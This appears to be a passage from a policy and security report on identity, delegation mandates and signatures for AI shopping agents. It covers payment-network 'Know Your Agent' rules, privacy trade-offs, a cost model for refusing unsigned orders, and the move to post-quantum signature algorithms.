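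Domain owners were just as careless with DMARC templates. Presumably, wallets will offer templates too, and most users will accept whatever limit they are shown. If so, a wallet that fills in the lowest limit that covers the request would protect more people than one that asks them to choose.

NIST also reports that many people give agents their own passwords. The shop then sees an ordinary customer login and doesn't know there is an agent to check. If signing takes more effort than typing a password, a signing requirement could push more people to do this. NIST concludes that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". Attestations spread on PyPI because they were easy to adopt.

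### Who proposes agent identity, and on what terms

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing a mandate. It proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, an ID that would contain a unique identifier. The ID could also link to documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created. If an agent flooded several websites with faulty requests, each site could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could then shut the agent down.

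Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require providers of highly consequential services to ask for IDs, for example when an AI system makes a large financial transaction. But they recommend only "limited experimentation" for now, and they want services to remain open to agents without an ID. A bank might limit how many transactions such an agent can make in an hour. This is closer to Gmail slowing down mail from domains without a DMARC record, and much milder than default distrust.

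South and colleagues describe how a service could verify whom an agent acts for. Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three tokens:

1. An identity provider such as Google issues a token that identifies the user.
2. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which contains references to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

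The service checks all three before it lets the agent act. South and colleagues do not ask for a law requiring services to do this. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) took the subject to the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect.

NIST's own work is voluntary and begins inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to build example systems and publish a practice guide. The project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, such as an unknown agent arriving at an online shop. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and NIST still plans the project.

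Payment companies could make agent identity compulsory in practice without any law. In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began to align their "Know Your Agent" rules, a name that echoes the "know your customer" checks banks carry out. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists what the effort covers:

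- A validated operator, cardholder or organisation has to stand behind each agent.
- Each agent undergoes an assessment against security and behavioural requirements.
- The networks keep monitoring its transactions after that.

Each network will still make its own decisions about agents. The announcement sets no date after which unidentified agents can't pay, and no rule on liability. But an agent that can use neither Visa nor Mastercard would be of little use to most shoppers in Europe or America, so a shared entry requirement would come close to a mandate. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol* reports that Ant's own protocol also gives agents a trust rating separate from their identity. That would let a network restrict an agent gradually, which it can't do by revoking a certificate.

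Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that the government may need "digital birth certificates" for agents on its own networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Agencies do not yet share a system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from CISA and partner agencies recommends that organisations treat every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

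The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives similar advice for other countries in *AI Standards for Global Impact*. It calls for ways to register agents and for delegation that people can trace and revoke. It also records the view that identity systems for humans work fairly well because societies enforce them and give people reasons to use them. A standard for agents would not by itself provide that enforcement or those incentives.

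#### What the law requires now

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require an AI agent to sign its requests or orders. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The article protects people, so it does little for a shop whose server takes the order. EU payment law requires banks to authenticate the customer for most online payments, but it has no such rule for the customer's agent.

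The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf. South and colleagues point to its rule on errors. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one misses an error because it skipped the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of the error. A shop that had agreed to check mandates and then ignored one could therefore lose the sale in court, but the law does not require the shop to agree to such a procedure.

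### Privacy, small developers and self-run agents

If an agent uses the same ID at every shop, the ID could also be used to track its user. South and colleagues concede that under their scheme an identity provider such as Google could see which services a person's agent visits and build a profile of that person. Chan and colleagues add that the company running the agent would probably keep a database linking IDs to accounts, which criminals could steal and governments could demand. Advertisers could recognise a long-running agent and try to influence what it recommends. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

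Designers can reduce this exposure by having the identity provider give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that two shops can't match their records. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user stores, let the agent reveal only the facts a shop needs, without contacting the provider each time. But reputation depends on a stable name. If Ana's agent has a different pseudonym at every shop, a shop that catches it testing stolen cards can't warn the next one. Helper, as the operator, can still connect the pseudonyms, since it knows which account is behind each one and can close that account. Users would then have to trust Helper with a record of everything they buy.

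Small developers have a different complaint, which is cost. If Ravi wrote a shopping agent for his choir, he could generate a key in seconds but might be unable to pay for a security assessment. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that gives websites free certificates automatically. Encryption became normal on the web without a law because browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites and owners could fix the problem for free.

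That is the best precedent for a quick and fairly easy change, but it addresses only part of the problem. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a domain, and it issues certificates for fraudsters' domains too. Likewise, a shop would learn little from a free agent identity about whether to trust the agent. The payment networks want to know more, and the more they check, the more Ravi has to pay or prove. The networks could exempt small purchases or, as Google did for hobbyists on Android, agents with only a few users.

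People who run an agent on their own computer have no operator to sign for them. Chan and colleagues fear that an ID requirement could lock them out of services or force them to use a company's agent. Payments have an advantage over web requests here, because under AP2 Ana can sign the mandate with a key her bank recognises, and her agent can use a key she generated at home. The Know Your Agent plan also lets a cardholder be the party behind an agent. It is still unclear how a home-made agent would pass the assessment of its behaviour, since the owner can change the agent the next day.

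Having an ID stolen could harm an innocent person more than having no ID. If a criminal uses Ravi's key to commit fraud, the records will point to Ravi, who may lack the money or expertise to show the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### When refusal pays

Before refusing orders without a valid signature, a network has to weigh the fraud it would stop against the honest orders it would lose. As a made-up example, suppose agents place 1,000,000 orders a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Suppose also that 60% of the fraudulent orders fail the check, as do 2% of the honest ones, because of expired keys, software errors and operators that don't sign. Refusing every order that failed would stop 6,000 fraudulent orders and 19,800 honest ones.

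Let $L$ be the average loss from a fraud and $C$ the average cost of a false rejection. With $H$ honest and $F$ fraudulent orders, of which shares $a$ and $b$ fail the check, refusal pays if

$$bF \cdot L > aH \cdot C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{aH}{bF}.$$

| Honest orders that fail | Fraudulent orders that fail | Honest orders refused | Frauds refused | Refusal pays if a fraud costs more than |
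|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 19,800 | 6,000 | 3.3 false rejections |
| 0.2% | 60% | 1,980 | 6,000 | 0.33 false rejections |
| 0.2% | 10% | 1,980 | 1,000 | 1.98 false rejections |

In the second row, operators and shops have repaired nine tenths of the honest failures, and the threshold is a tenth of its value in the first. In the third, criminals have learned to get valid signatures, as they did with SPF and code signing, and the check stops only a tenth of the fraud. The figure of 1.98 understates the check's value, because criminals would return to unsigned orders, which take less effort, if the network stopped refusing them.

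The right decision also varies from shop to shop, so one rule for all shops would suit some of them badly. Suppose a camera shop pays €800 for a camera and sells it for €900. A fraud costs it €820, including a €20 dispute fee, while a false rejection costs it €100 in profit. The ratio is 8.2, so refusal saves money in all three rows. A software seller that charges €50 for a licence loses only the €20 fee to a fraud, because another copy costs it nothing, but loses €50 when it rejects an honest buyer. Its ratio is 0.4, so refusal saves money only in the second row.

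These calculations also assume that the same party bears both $L$ and $C$. If the bank pays for fraud, $L$ is zero for the shop, which will want to accept every order, even suspicious ones. A liability shift moves $L$ to the shop, which already bears its share of $C$ when it loses a sale, so the shop has reason to weigh the two. Email has no comparable arrangement. The provider decides which messages to deliver, but the sender bears the loss when a legitimate message is blocked, and the reader loses money when a fraudulent one gets through.

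Instead of accepting or refusing a failed order outright, the network can have someone review it or ask the customer to confirm it. Suppose this costs €2 per order, a false rejection costs €10, and the review is always right. In the first row, reviewing all 25,800 failed orders would cost €51,600, while refusing them would cost €198,000 in lost honest business. In the second row, review would cost €15,960 and refusal €19,800. Review is therefore much better when many honest orders fail. When few do, the two cost nearly the same, and refusal avoids the delay and the mistakes reviewers make in practice.

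### From reports to refusal

The calculation suggests that a network has to measure honest failures, then reduce them, before it refuses anything. The targets in the table are again only illustrations.

| Stage | What the network does with orders that fail | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | accepts them, and tells the operator and the shop which check failed | it knows how many honest and fraudulent orders fail |
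| Repair | accepts them, and helps operators fix the causes | honest failures have fallen from 2% to 0.2% |
| Review | asks the customer to confirm, or has staff check the order | reviews show that a refusal would stop enough fraud to pay |
| Refusal | refuses them where fraud costs more than the threshold | it goes back to review if honest failures rise |

Card networks can carry out the first stage better than mailbox providers could, because customers dispute fraudulent charges and a network can look up which of the failed orders ended in a dispute. Cardholders often have about 120 days to dispute a charge, so four or five months of reports would be a reasonable minimum. The network also has to allow for customers who regret a purchase and call it fraud.

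During repair, the network should look at each operator separately, because an average failure rate of 0.2% can include operators whose orders all fail. The 1,980 honest orders that fail each day could all come from four small operators that send 495 orders each. A network that finds such a cluster, like the SPF errors that came from two hosting companies, can fix thousands of failures with a few calls, and it should do so before it starts refusing orders.

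The reporting stage needs an end date for each operator. Without one, many domain owners stayed at `p=none`, whereas most US federal domains reached `p=reject` under their one-year deadline. A payment network could give each operator twelve months. An operator that could show a cause outside its control, such as a fault in a popular wallet, might get one extension. Once the time ran out, the network would send the operator's failed orders to review, and shops would lose their fraud protection on those orders.

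The network also needs a rule for when to abandon the plan to refuse orders. If honest failures stay near 2% after two years of repair, the fault probably lies in the design, as it did when mailing-list messages failed DMARC checks. The network should then drop the plan and keep signatures as one piece of evidence among others. Otherwise operators would have to maintain a system that never protects anyone.

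Chan and colleagues suggest asking for IDs only on large transactions, which fits this scheme. The loss from a fraud rises with the amount, while part of the harm from a false rejection, such as a customer's annoyance and a call to the help desk, stays about the same. Refusal will therefore usually become worthwhile first on expensive orders. Ravi's choir could keep buying sheet music with an agent that no network has assessed.

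### Replacing the signature algorithms

All of these schemes depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in practical time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

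In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), from three days earlier, eight companies had committed to supporting a faster transition. They include Google and Microsoft, which check much of the world's mail, and Cloudflare, which checks signed agent requests.

The new signatures are much larger. A typical elliptic-curve signature today takes 64 bytes and a 2048-bit RSA signature takes 256, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420. The seven signatures in Ana's ticket purchase, counting the mandates, the order and the receipts, would grow from 448 bytes in total to about 17,000. A wallet can handle that easily, but under Web Bot Auth the agent would add about 3,200 characters to every page request it signs, and a DKIM key of this type would no longer fit into the small packets that DNS normally uses.

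Getting verifiers to change takes longer than creating new keys. The IETF standardised Ed25519 signatures for DKIM in 2018, but Red Sift's test showed that many mailbox providers still can't verify them. If a sender switches before its receivers do, its legitimate mail will fail verification. The sender can attach both an old and a new signature during the transition, but as long as a verifier accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the old one. The new algorithm therefore protects against forgery only once verifiers refuse the old one. They can decide when to do that as they would for unsigned orders, by counting how many legitimate messages or purchases still depend on the old algorithm.

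Mandates pose another problem because people may need them as evidence months after the purchase. If somebody learns to forge the old signatures in the meantime, Ana could plausibly deny a mandate she signed, or a dishonest shop could forge one she never saw. Wallets and shops can guard against this by having a timestamp service sign a hash of each stored record with a new algorithm before the old one is broken.

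The post-quantum algorithms that replace today's signature schemes may need replacing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at such attacks, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. The FIDO Alliance is still writing its standards for agent payments, so it can require wallets and shops to support at least two unrelated algorithms from the start. It can also let the networks switch one off without waiting for every operator to update its software.
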